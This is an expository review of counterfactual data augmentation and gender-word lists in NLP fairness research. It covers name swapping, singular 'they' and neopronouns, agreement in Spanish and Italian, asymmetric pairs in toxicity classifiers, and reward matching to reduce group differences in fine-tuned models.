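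The test somewhat favours name swapping, because its passages are full of names and a model trained on codes like "E1" has seen fewer names. On the more varied OntoNotes text, name swapping lowered every model's accuracy by at most 0.8 points, while hiding names left the two SpanBERT models' accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. Xie and colleagues conclude that name swapping suits tasks that mostly involve personal names.

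### Names are not genders

A name is only a clue to someone's gender. Treating Taylor as a woman's name will be wrong for many people called Taylor, and a list with one column per gender has no place for a name used equally for both. *WinoPron* (2024) makes a related criticism of Rudinger and colleagues' sentences, which use a pronoun's gender to stand for a person's social gender.

The matching procedure limits the harm from guessing a name's gender wrongly. Suppose it pairs Taylor with Jordan, another name common for both men and women. "Taylor lost his keys" then becomes "Jordan lost her keys", which is a natural sentence even if the list has Taylor as a woman's name. The method also changes only training text, so an occasional wrong guess does much less harm than it would in software that addresses people by a gender inferred from their names.

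Leaving names off the list also has drawbacks, because the program must then apply the veto, hide the names or leave mismatches such as "Elizabeth ... he". The results support including names for text about people with common English names.

### Names from other countries

The case is weaker for names from other countries, because the counts come from American births. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. If the list pairs it with Andrew, a sentence about the Italian composer Andrea Gabrieli and "his" madrigals would become one about Andrew Gabrieli and "her" madrigals. Xie and colleagues point out that Chinese names are in principle gender-neutral, so a swap could not rely on them to indicate gender.

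A name missing from the list stays the same while the pronouns around it change. The names intervention does not use the veto, so if Sunita is not among the 2,500 women's names, "Sunita said she was tired" becomes "Sunita said he was tired". The method would then produce worse text about people whose names are not common in America. Nicknames cause the same problem because official records seldom include them.

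Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest adding names from other languages and learning which nicknames belong to which names, possibly from coreference chains. A program could also keep the veto for any name it does not recognise. Using coreference chains for nicknames or for the veto would bring back the coreference software that the names intervention avoids, but only for part of the text.

### Race, age and class

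Names also suggest race, age and class, which the matching does not account for. Khan and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which employers received identical résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. The names affected who got a call back, and researchers have since found similar racial bias in language models that assess résumés. If the list pairs Lakisha with Greg, the swap may change a character's apparent race as well as gender, so any change in a model's behaviour could come from either.

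Age causes a similar problem. The counts combine births from well over a century, so a name popular in 1920 can match one popular in 2010. For example, "Mildred had just retired" could become "Jayden had just retired".

Counter-GAP indicates how much names matter apart from gender. Swapping names between people of the same gender changed whether BERT-base was right in 16.0% of comparisons, and changing the genders as well raised this to 20.8%. For SpanBERT-large, the figures were 6.0% and 7.5%. Most of the instability therefore came from swapping the names, so a difference after a name swap is not necessarily gender bias.

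A program could also match names by decade of birth or, if it had the data, by how often each name belongs to each racial group. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that a similar procedure might reduce racial bias, but expect that suitable pairs could be hard to find. Birth counts give no direct information about class. Each added requirement also leaves fewer close matches, so paired names would differ more in frequency or in how strongly they indicate gender.

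Xie and colleagues avoid much of this in their test by swapping names within a passage. Tom, Herbert, Julia and Maria come from the same story, so their names are likely to suit the same period and social world. This method needs no national list of name pairs, but a program still has to guess each name's gender. It also works only where a text names as many men as women, and a biography of Elizabeth may contain no man's name to swap with hers.

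## What does a two-column list of male and female words leave out?

A typical list of gender words, written for English, has one column for men and one for women. It has no entry for someone who goes by "they", or for words such as "sibling" that fit anybody. It also fails for men and women in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, where articles, adjectives or verbs change form to match a noun's gender. A table of word pairs doesn't track which words in a sentence have to change with the noun.

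### Four things called gender

Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, criticise what they call the "folk" model of gender. In that model everyone is male or female from birth, nobody changes, and the words people use always match. They separate four kinds of gender that the model runs together:

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | A class of nouns that decides the form of nearby words | Spanish "ingeniero experto" but "ingeniera experta" |
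| Lexical | Part of a word's meaning, even when no real person is meant | "son" in "Every son loves his parents" |
| Referential | The gender that words give to a particular person | "she", said of somebody |
| Social | What people expect or assume | hearing "My cousin is a librarian" and picturing a woman |

A person may use different pronouns in different settings or at different times. Some men who perform in drag go by "she" on stage and "he" elsewhere. If a job applicant has changed his pronouns, a program that assumes nobody ever does may miss part of his work history.

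*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) adds that pronouns do not map one-to-one to genders. Its survey covered 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI. 84% used "they", 26% "she", 16% "he" and one person "xe", and nearly a third used more than one set. For each of three language tasks, more than 84% of respondents could think of a bad outcome for non-binary people. Respondents rated the harms of machine translation as the most severe. The sample is small, and all but two respondents were white.

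The "she" column therefore lists words, not women, and a third column for "they" would not be a list of non-binary people either. Dev and colleagues also warn against treating all non-binary genders as one.

### What "they" does to the list

"They" is harder to handle than "she" in almost every respect. The exception is that its forms "they", "them", "their" and "theirs" are all different, so "their" always becomes "her" before a noun and "theirs" always becomes "hers".

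"They" can also be plural. In the invented sentence "Maria thanked the engineers before she left", replacing "she" with "they" makes it sound as if the engineers left. The verb may have to change too, but only where the pronoun is its subject. "Maria is at home because she is ill" should become "Maria is at home because they are ill", with the first "is" unchanged.

Swapping back is even harder, because both "he" and "she" become "they", and the text may already contain a plural "they" that should stay. The program therefore has to resolve coreference to find whom each "they" refers to, and it has to know which pronoun that person had before. With three columns, it could instead rotate the pronouns, from "he" to "she" to "they" and back to "he", so that three rounds restore the text, but it would still have to tell singular "they" from plural. Some software doesn't support a third column.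 *FairLangProc* (2025), a package of bias-mitigation methods, stores its pairs in a dictionary that gives each word one replacement, so "she" can become "he" or "they" but not both.

### Teaching a grammar checker singular "they"

Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023), in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, built such a swap at the writing-software company Grammarly. Grammar-correction programs were changing "I asked Alex their phone number" to "his phone number", and "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists". Lund and colleagues suspected that the training text used "they" far more often as a plural than as a singular, so any new examples had to be clearly singular.

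Their program finds the coreference chains that contain "he" or "she" and replaces the pronoun with singular "they" only if the chain also contains a singular noun or name, such as "Alex". A parser then finds the verbs that go with the pronoun, and another program supplies their plural forms. "Himself" and "herself" become "themself", which is more clearly singular than "themselves". Each training example pairs a faulty sentence with its correction, so the program discards any pair in which it can't make the same swap in both sentences.

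Gendered nouns stay unchanged. Two earlier methods for producing neutral text replaced these nouns, turning "fireman" into "firefighter", for example. But an actress may go by "they", and sentences about such people are rare. The grammar checker seemed especially likely to "correct" those sentences.

The method produced about 63,000 sentences with singular "they" from a corpus of more than 2 million sentences by English learners. Ordinary male-female swapping produced 254,000. Lund and colleagues took 50,000 of each and trained a grammar checker called GECToR with and without them, ten times per setting. They tested it on 195 sentences containing "he" or "she" and on the same sentences with "they". The score is out of 100 and penalises wrong corrections more than missed ones.

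| Swapped sentences added | Score with "he" or "she" | Score with "they" | Gap | Biased corrections of "they" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 56.3 | 50.5 | 5.9 | 32 |
| Male-female | 55.8 | 50.3 | 5.4 | 34 |
| Singular "they" | 55.7 | 54.3 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Both | 56.3 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 7 |

The last column counts sentences in which the program gave the person a gendered pronoun, turned one person into several, or changed "themself" to "themselves".

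The male-female row matters most for choosing a list, because training the program on swaps between "he" and "she" barely improved its performance on "they". A test using only male and female words would also have missed the problem, since the program's scores on original and male-female swapped sentences differed by less than one point even before this training.

The test somewhat favours the method, since the same procedure produced the training sentences and the first draft of the test sentences, which people then checked. It also doesn't test turning "they" back into "he". For that, a program has to find the coreference chains for "they", which coreference software does less well than finding those for "he". Lund and colleagues cite a result from Cao and Daumé's collection of texts by and about trans people, where 35% of the pronouns are singular "they". The best system scored 34% on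 that collection, against 60% on a standard test.

### Neopronouns and neutral nouns

Neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze", can be simpler list entries than "they". For example, the set "xe, xem, xyr, xyrs, xemself" has a separate form for each role and is never plural. Some people use "it", which would be a far worse list entry because most uses of "it" do not refer to a person. Lund and colleagues thought their method might extend to neopronouns but did not try it.

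Language models have much more trouble with neopronouns, such as "xe", than with "he" and "she". *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that told a model which pronouns a person used and then asked it to fill a gap. Accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 31.0% for neutral pronouns and 7.6% for neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found the same order in most of the models it tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3. It also found that "xe", "ze" and "ey" caused fewer problems than rarer sets such as "thon" and "vi". When models replaced a neopronoun, they most often chose "he" or "she". None of these models is current, but the results suggest that a list can't treat all neopronouns as one entry.

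Neutral nouns cause a different problem because they are often less specific than gendered ones. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) prompts a model to replace both "boy" and "son" with "child", and both "uncle" and "aunt" with "relative". The word "child" alone doesn't show whether to change it back to "boy" or "son". And when "My uncle taught me to drive" becomes "My relative taught me to drive", the reader can no longer tell that the teacher was a parent's brother.

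### Lists with three columns

For their experiments, You and colleagues compiled a lexicon with three columns. They report 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms, although the printed columns are longer. The neutral column has pronouns, family words such as "sibling" and "spouse", and many job titles, such as "firefighter" and "fisherperson".

The lexicon counts words and does not swap them, so it needs no counterparts. If $c_g$ is the number of words from column $g$ in a text of $w$ words, the score is

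$$R_g = \frac{c_g}{w}.$$

Counting words does not require choosing a replacement for "child", but it still mishandles plural "they". In the made-up sentence "The boys said they were late", the score counts "they" as neutral although it refers to boys. The neutral column includes "themselves" but omits "themself" and all neopronouns. "Actor" and "host" are in the masculine column, though people also use them for women.

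You et al. were more careful with the sentences they generated for training and testing. Each sentence has exactly one gendered or neutral noun and at least one matching pronoun, so the pronoun shows whether "actor" means a man. Each of the three categories has 8,600 sentences, and two people who checked a sample of 200 agreed with almost all the labels.

You et al. looked for the units inside a model that respond mainly to one category (feminine, masculine or neutral). They asked two models to rewrite sentences in a target gender, switched off the units for the other two categories, and checked whether the share of words from the target column rose. It rose slightly in all four combinations of model and dataset for the feminine and masculine targets, but in only one for the neutral target. Neutral wording may be harder to locate in a model, or the count may be too crude to show a rise, since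 the neutral column mixes singular "they", plural "they" and common words such as "people" and "manager".

### Labelling people instead of words

A different approach is to record how a text refers to a particular person. For *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), 100 native English speakers wrote 640 short texts, each about one main person. The labels record whether the text uses a name, job, title or family word for that person, which gender people associate with that word, and whether the pronoun is "he", "she", "they" or absent.

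A text can use a feminine title and a neutral pronoun for the same person. In one text, a former pupil remembers "Miss Wren" as a teacher and writes "they helped me". A count with a third column for neutral words would include one feminine and one neutral word, but it would not show that both refer to the same person.

Kotek and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite the texts in April 2025, once as journalism and once as comedy. They counted a rewrite as a failure if it added a gendered pronoun that the original lacked or changed the person's gender. Fewer than 5% of rewrites failed when the original used "he" or "she". Failures were common when the original used "they" or no pronoun, especially with titles and family words, and the added pronouns followed stereotypes. For example, GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" for a "Mrs. Thompson" but kept "they" inside a quotation.

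The models also mistook singular "they" for a plural. In one text, "They seem fine" referred to a new neighbour, Mr. Jackson, but Gemini's version was about "the Jacksons". Current models may do better, but these errors are easy to miss with a word list because "they" still appears in the output.

Kotek and colleagues left neopronouns out of their dataset because none of their writers used them. Eight people who did use them read the texts and confirmed that neopronouns could replace "they" throughout. The replacement is possible because the labels show whom "they" refers to. The dataset also has no text in which, for example, a "mom" goes by "he", because the writers found such combinations confusing.

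### The case for two columns

One practical advantage two columns still have is that they yield more data. In the grammar experiment, the same corpus produced four times as many male-female swaps as sentences with singular "they", and the test sets had 556 and 195 sentences, respectively.

Two columns also make a narrow claim easy to check. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, used online biographies labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. For each profession, they compared how often a classifier recognised it in men's and in women's biographies. CDA reduced the typical difference from 15.7 to 14.2 percentage points and barely changed overall accuracy, but the difference grew in 39% of the professions. This comparison requires enough labelled biographies for each gender in every profession, and few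 datasets have enough for people who use "they".

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that gender is not binary and say they followed the labels in the data. That is reasonable if the conclusion is about men and women in those biographies. But calling the result a reduction in "gender bias" without qualification overstates it, because the grammar experiment shows that success with "he" and "she" does not necessarily carry over to "they".

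### When the rest of the sentence must agree

English has few words that change with a noun's gender. In Spanish, "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman. A table that pairs only "ingeniero" with "ingeniera" would turn the first phrase into "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical. Adding "experto" and "experta" to the table doesn't solve the problem, because "experto" also describes things. "Un informe experto" (an expert report) would wrongly become "un informe experta".

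Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, solved this by listing only the nouns for people and working out the rest from grammar. For "Los ingenieros son expertos" (the engineers are skilled), the method has four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence. A program finds each word's dictionary form and grammatical tags, such as "masculine, plural", and a parser works out which words depend on which.
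2. Change the tag of one noun. "Ingenieros" becomes feminine.
3. Infer the other tags. The article and the adjective become feminine, and the verb stays the same.
4. Produce the new forms, giving "Las ingenieras son expertas".

The third step is the difficult one. In Zmigrod and colleagues' German example, "Der Arzt sitzt auf einem Stuhl" (the doctor sits on a chair), both nouns are masculine. Making every word feminine gives "Die Ärztin sitzt auf einer Stuhl", which has the wrong article for "Stuhl". Only "Arzt" and the words grammatically linked to it should change.

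The method scores each possible set of tags. Let $m_i$ be the tag of word $i$, $p_i$ its part of speech, and $T$ the set of links between words, each with a type $\ell$ such as "adjective of". The probability of a set of tags $\mathbf{m}$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell).$$

The factor $\psi$ is high when two linked words have tags that go together, which the program learns from annotated sentences. The factor $\phi_i$ is a number $\alpha$ greater than 1 if word $i$ keeps its old tag and 1 if it does not, so a tag changes only when the gain in $\psi$ outweighs the loss of $\alpha$. Once the noun is feminine, a masculine article still has the factor $\alpha$ but a low $\psi$, so the feminine article scores higher. "Stuhl" has no such conflict and keeps its tag. This model is a Markov random field.

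### What the 2019 method achieved

Native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. The method produced the right form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, though those figures seem to include words that needed no change. Of the tags that should have changed, it found about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, where verbs can also mark gender. Fixed rules for each language found only 51% and 40%.

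Many of the misses involve a second noun for the same person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), the method may change "ingeniero" to the feminine "ingeniera" but leave "escritor" masculine, because it has no information about which words refer to the same person (coreference). Adding this information would create loops in the network of links, and the exact calculation would no longer work.

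Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, French, Hebrew and Italian. The table gives the log-probabilities of three Spanish phrases meaning "the good engineer". A log-probability closer to zero means the phrase is more probable.

| Phrase | Original text | Simple word swap added | Four-step swap added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| El ingeniero bueno | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
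| La ingeniera buena | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

The simple swap did not narrow the difference between the two correct phrases, and it made the model rank the ungrammatical phrase above both. The four-step swap cut the difference from 3.7 to 2.0. Across the four languages, it reduced the measure of stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. It generally preserved grammar better than the simple swap, except in Hebrew.

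### Italian and the professor called Maria

The method changes a noun's grammatical gender, which does not always match the person's gender. *GFG* (Frenda, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for gender-fair Italian, gives the example "il professore ordinario Maria Rossi" (full professor Maria Rossi). The article, noun and adjective are masculine, but the professor is a woman. Changing all three to the feminine gives "la professoressa ordinaria Maria Rossi", which a program would record as a swap from man to woman, although both phrases refer to the same woman.

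A grammatically feminine phrase can also refer to people of any gender. One neutral replacement for the masculine "gli iscritti" (those enrolled) is "le persone iscritte" (the enrolled people). All three words are feminine because "persona" is a feminine noun, so a list sorted by grammatical gender would put the phrase in the women's column.

Masculine plurals are a bigger problem because they are so common. "I cittadini" can mean male citizens or citizens in general, while "le cittadine" means only women. Swapping them can change who the sentence is about as well as their gender. In Italian university documents, annotators marked 3,772 expressions that used one gender for a mixed group, 597 that used one gender for an unspecified person, and only 31 mismatches like Maria Rossi's.

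Some sentences mark a person's gender without containing a noun for that person. "I stayed there for a whole month" does not reveal the speaker's gender in English, but in Italian a man says "sono rimasto" and a woman says "sono rimasta". Zmigrod and colleagues' method starts from a noun for a person, so it cannot change the gender in such sentences.

A neutral version needs either new wording or a new ending. In Italian, "i professori" (the professors) can become "coloro che insegnano" (those who teach) or, with the letter schwa, "lə professorə". Word-for-word replacement can produce the schwa form but not the rewording. *FairQE* (2026) has language models write feminine, masculine and neutral versions of translations, but its prompts forbid paraphrasing and restructuring, so they would rule out "coloro che insegnano".

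### Recent work on translation and hiring

*ConGA* (2026) sets out a way to label gender in translations from English to Italian. Each label has a letter for the gender, including one for "ambiguous", and a number that identifies the person or group. No English list of gender words would include "we", but it gets a feminine label in a sentence about women who "have been trained to think that we are overreacting", where the correct Italian adjective is the feminine "reattive".

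Translation programs still get feminine forms wrong more often than masculine ones. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) tested speech translation into Spanish, French and Italian. One model used the right gender for 77% to 81% of feminine terms and 91% to 94% of masculine ones, and other models got fewer than half of the feminine terms right. Swapped data made by translating English sentences is therefore likely to have more errors in the copies about women.

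Grammatical agreement also complicates comparisons between languages. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) changes the gender of job candidates' profiles to see whether a search program ranks them differently. The French, Spanish and German profiles need extensive rewriting, while the English ones often hardly change. The paper treats this difference as a check, since a small change in English should barely affect the ranking. But a larger effect in French could come from the number of altered words as well as from bias. Rewording the same number of French words without changing anyone's gender would help separate the two causes.

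## When should a swap change the answer?

Two words can be interchangeable in one sentence and not in another. In a constructed example, a toxicity classifier should give "The girl threw the ball" and "The boy threw the ball" the same score. But "You throw like a girl" is an insult, while "You throw like a boy" hardly is (also constructed). Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is more likely to be toxic than "That's so straight" because only "gay" is also used as an insult.

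These are asymmetric pairs, meaning the text and its swapped version should not receive the same output. Counterfactual token fairness makes no exception for them, so a classifier that satisfies it with a small tolerance must give both sentences nearly the same score. If that score is low, the classifier misses the insult, which harms gay people.

Garg and colleagues wrote that the condition should apply only to pairs that call for the same answer. Their formula allows this because $\Phi(x)$ can leave out any swapped version. Knowing which versions to leave out is hard because it depends on the task and on the people reading the text, and a term list has no information about either.

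### What the penalty cost

Garg and colleagues compared their original classifier with the one they had penalised most heavily for score differences, using toxic comments that contained protected terms. The penalised classifier got 83 comments wrong that the original had got right, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these belonged to asymmetric pairs. The penalised classifier also corrected 20 of the original's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

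We should expect some loss of this kind. If a comment is toxic only because of the protected term, a classifier that has learned to ignore the term has no other evidence of toxicity. But asymmetric pairs account for only about a third of the new errors, and that figure is based on one person's judgement.

### Why sparing toxic comments did not help

Garg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to comments that human raters had marked as non-toxic. They reasoned that most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, but an attack on one group may stop being an attack when it names another.

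Fryer and colleagues provide some support for this. They replaced references to Islam in non-toxic comments with references to Christianity, and every comment they rated on this point kept its label. They had excluded toxic comments, since many were toxic only because of a slur and replacing it would change the label. The rule still has exceptions. Garg and colleagues note that a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic if the swap changes the phrase to "white power".

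Restricting the penalty to non-toxic comments made little difference to the result. In the original classifier, toxic comments and their swapped versions differed in score by 0.241 on average. The difference fell to 0.010 with the penalty on all comments and to 0.029 with the penalty on non-toxic comments alone. The classifier trained with the restricted penalty had learned to score the groups similarly even in toxic comments, where the penalty was not applied.

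The word vectors explain why. The classifier stored one vector for each word and used it in every comment. Write the score as $s(c, v)$, where $c$ is the rest of the comment and $v$ is the vector of the protected term. To reduce the penalty on harmless comments, training moved the vectors of the protected terms closer together. But if $v_{\text{gay}} \approx v_{\text{straight}}$, then

$$s(c, v_{\text{gay}}) \approx s(c, v_{\text{straight}}) \quad \text{for every } c,$$

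including "That's so ...". The average similarity between the terms' vectors reached 0.81 out of 1 under the restricted penalty, close to the 0.87 that the full penalty produced.

### Choosing contexts by likelihood

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, selected contexts differently. They used GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each post and its swapped versions, and applied the penalty only to swapped versions at least as probable as the original. A sentence built on a stereotype should become less probable when it names another group, so this rule is meant to exclude those pairs.

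They tested the method on posts from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. It scored 73.3 out of 100 for detecting hate speech on Gab and 82.0 on Stormfront. Penalising every swap of a non-hateful post, as Garg and colleagues had done, gave 70.0 and 77.6. The new method also evened out scores more on simple template sentences, where the group should not matter.

However, the rule's result depends on which sentence is the original. If GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "That's so gay" than to "That's so straight", the method drops the pair when the first sentence is the original but keeps it when the second is. Probability is also a poor guide to fairness. GPT-2 may assign a higher probability to "The Muslim council condemned the terrorist attack" (a constructed example) than to the same sentence about another group. The method would then exempt a harmless news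 report from equal treatment because of a stereotype.

### Three labels for prompts

For a model that gives advice, the question is whether two people who differ only in race or gender should get the same answer. Demir and colleagues built a dataset of 2,582 prompt pairs for this question. The prompts differ in race (black or white) in 1,636 pairs and in gender (female or male) in the other 946. Each pair has one of three labels.

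| Label | Pairs | What the two answers should be like | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | The same advice, in the same depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Different where the group matters | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

A pair is dependent if, for example, a health risk differs between the groups or one of the prompts describes something impossible. Demir and colleagues wrote the labelling policy with domain experts, but a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, used it to label the pairs.

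They then studied how ordinary training affects a small model, Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that never mention a person, and then used reinforcement learning. In this second step, the model writes 16 answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable.

The answers became more helpful, but differences between groups widened. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the largest gap of the five training methods compared on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The resulting model gave general advice when asked how to choose a Medicare plan for a "white grandma", but for a "black grandma" it recommended "culturally competent" support and a search for a "Black Medicare navigator".

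The reward model helps explain this. Answers scored higher, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, under the version of the prompt the model had written them for, so training rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group. The reward model also scores the same answer higher under the white and male versions of a prompt, as described earlier, but that preference does no harm here because training compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt.

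### Matching the rewards

Demir and colleagues tried four training methods to counter this, all using invariant pairs. The most literal one pushes the model to produce the same next word for both prompts, which also penalises harmless differences such as a name or a pronoun. Another averages an answer's rewards under the two prompts, but this does not stop uneven treatment, because rewards of 10 and 2 have a higher average than rewards of 5 and 5.

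The other two compare average rewards. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ the model's answers to them, and $r(x, y)$ the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If $\mu$ is the expected reward for answers to $x$ and $\mu'$ the expected reward for answers to $x'$, training tries to reduce

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2.$$

In practice it does so by adjusting the reward of each answer. For the $i$-th answer to $x$, the new reward is

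$$\tilde{r}_i - \alpha\,(\bar{r}_{-i} - \bar{r}')(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i}).$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\tilde{r}_i$ is that reward after the usual rescaling within the group of 16, $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average of the other 15 rewards, and $\bar{r}'$ is the average for the other prompt. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.1. Suppose answers to $x$ earn 2 points more on average than answers to the other prompt. An answer 1 point above its group's average then loses $0.1 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.2$, and an answer 1 point below gains 0.2. The signs are reversed for the other prompt, so the two averages move towards each other.

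This comparison has a flaw. A reward model learns only to rank answers to the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts need not be on the same scale. The last method avoids the flaw by comparing answers under one prompt at a time. It takes the answers to the male prompt, exchanges the gendered words using the rules described earlier, and scores the results under the female prompt. It then does the same in the other direction. With $\tau$ for the swap and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the model's answers, training reduces

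$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

Any preference that the reward model has for one prompt now affects both averages in a bracket equally and cancels out.

### What the matching achieved

Three language models gave each answer four scores, based on whether the advice, the tone and the user's assumed ability would be the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented on race or gender unasked. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered all four scores. The last method scored highest overall, and all five methods ended with similar rewards on prompts that don't mention anyone. On the Medicare prompts, the judges gave the last method 95 out of 100 and ordinary reinforcement learning 47. The judges agreed only modestly, so single scores like these are less reliable than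 the averages.

Multiple-choice tests would have missed much of this. On BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes, even ordinary training appeared to reduce bias. A model trained with the method that matches next words did well on multiple-choice tests, but its written advice still differed clearly by race. It told a black user who asked about saving money to turn to "Black-led financial institutions" and churches, but did not suggest this to a white user.

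Before reinforcement learning, the model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. Every method made it more helpful and, to varying degrees, less even-handed. The matching slowed the growth of differences in how the model treated the groups but did not stop it.

Demir and colleagues also trained on invariant and dependent pairs together, applying the matching only to the invariant ones. This worked better than the similar earlier attempt to spare toxic comments. Answer quality on dependent prompts stayed near its starting level, whereas it fell under ordinary training. There was still some spillover, since the model answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the right answer distinguished between groups. The gap on DiscrimEval also grew as much as it did under ordinary training.

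### Difference awareness

Those multiple-choice questions come from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), in which Wang, Phan and colleagues object to treating every difference between groups as bias. For example, US law has applied the military draft to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer about being drafted for both is wrong. The researchers reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 were based on the ideal of equal treatment.

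Their own collection has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer picks out one group. In the other half, it treats the groups the same. If a model picks the right group $A$ times in the first half and wrongly picks a group $W$ times in the second, its two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{1000} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + W}.$$

A model that always answers "both the same" scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that gets the first half entirely right but also picks a group every time in the second half scores 1 on DiffAware and only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

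Of the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring 0.95 or more, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new questions. Telling models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answer that neither gender was after being told to avoid bias. Telling models to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. Like a term list, a general instruction doesn't identify which situation the model is in.

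More recently, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) disputed in *DART* that models simply lean towards equal treatment. They gave Llama-3-8B the same kind of questions but asked only whether the right answer depended on a difference between groups. The model answered yes for 88.6% of them, although yes was correct for only about half, and it was right on 11.3% of the equal-treatment questions. Further training raised accuracy on those questions to 72.6% and hardly changed accuracy on the others.

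The first stage of Pan and colleagues' training had the side effect of making some of the model's explanations more harmful. When asked whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics in hiring a director of religious education, the model correctly answered that religion mattered but explained that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". A later stage retrained the model on safer explanations and cut the number of such cases by 72.6%.

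Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, propose that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they must judge relevance and answer in one step. They separated the two steps and got the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But DiffAware counts only questions where a difference matters, and in the first step Llama-3-8B labelled at least 98.9% of the questions in every set as ones where it does. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models picking a group more often, whether or not they should.

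### Who decides?

One side of the dispute wants equal treatment by default, with exceptions that must be justified. The labelling policy of Demir and colleagues is close to this. It treats a positively framed request as invariant unless there is a reason not to, and labelling a request dependent requires citing the specific content that should differ. This default is easy to check, as Wang and colleagues concede, because a tester only has to change the group and see whether the output changes. It also guards against answers that present stereotypes as helpful advice.

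The other side holds that ignoring group membership can harm the group with more at stake. Wang and colleagues argue that wrongly assuming a Muslim is a terrorist does more harm than assuming the same of an atheist, because it fits an existing stereotype. Treating both assumptions as equally harmful could misdirect moderators deciding which comments need urgent attention. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, adds that researchers measure and treat racism, sexism, ageism and ableism in the same way, although these forms of discrimination differ. On that view, a list of exceptions for race could not simply be reused for gender.

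The evidence so far favours different defaults for different tasks. In moderation, equal treatment may have let abuse through in the 27 asymmetric comments that Garg and colleagues found. In advice, Demir and colleagues found that a model added racial and gender commentary to answers that did not need it. Neither result is strong, since one comes from a small set of comments and the other from one small model.

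People can also dispute the labels. In the Medicare example, the ordinarily trained model also warned that Black seniors face disparities in access to care and quality of care. Demir and colleagues count the difference between the two answers as a failure, but Wang and colleagues might consider the warning useful. Both teams say that their value judgements can be contested.

Another option is to ask the public. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) showed crowd workers pairs of comments and asked whether a moderation system should treat them alike. A majority of workers said yes for 78.8% of the 500 pairs in a test set. Many of the other pairs replaced "boys" or "man" with the name of another kind of group. "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations, do you?" sounds like teasing, but with "Hindus" in place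 of "boys" it can sound like mockery of a religion.

Asymmetric pairs were much rarer when the swap stayed within one category. For word swaps between male and female, Christian and Muslim, or black and white, most raters wanted equal treatment in 97.5% of 240 pairs. The two studies used different wording and numbers of raters, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they support the earlier argument for keeping gender separate from other categories in the table.

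Dorner and colleagues also trained a program to find the pairs that people would exempt. At its standard setting, the program found only 28.6% of them, and removing the pairs it flagged did not clearly improve the final classifier.

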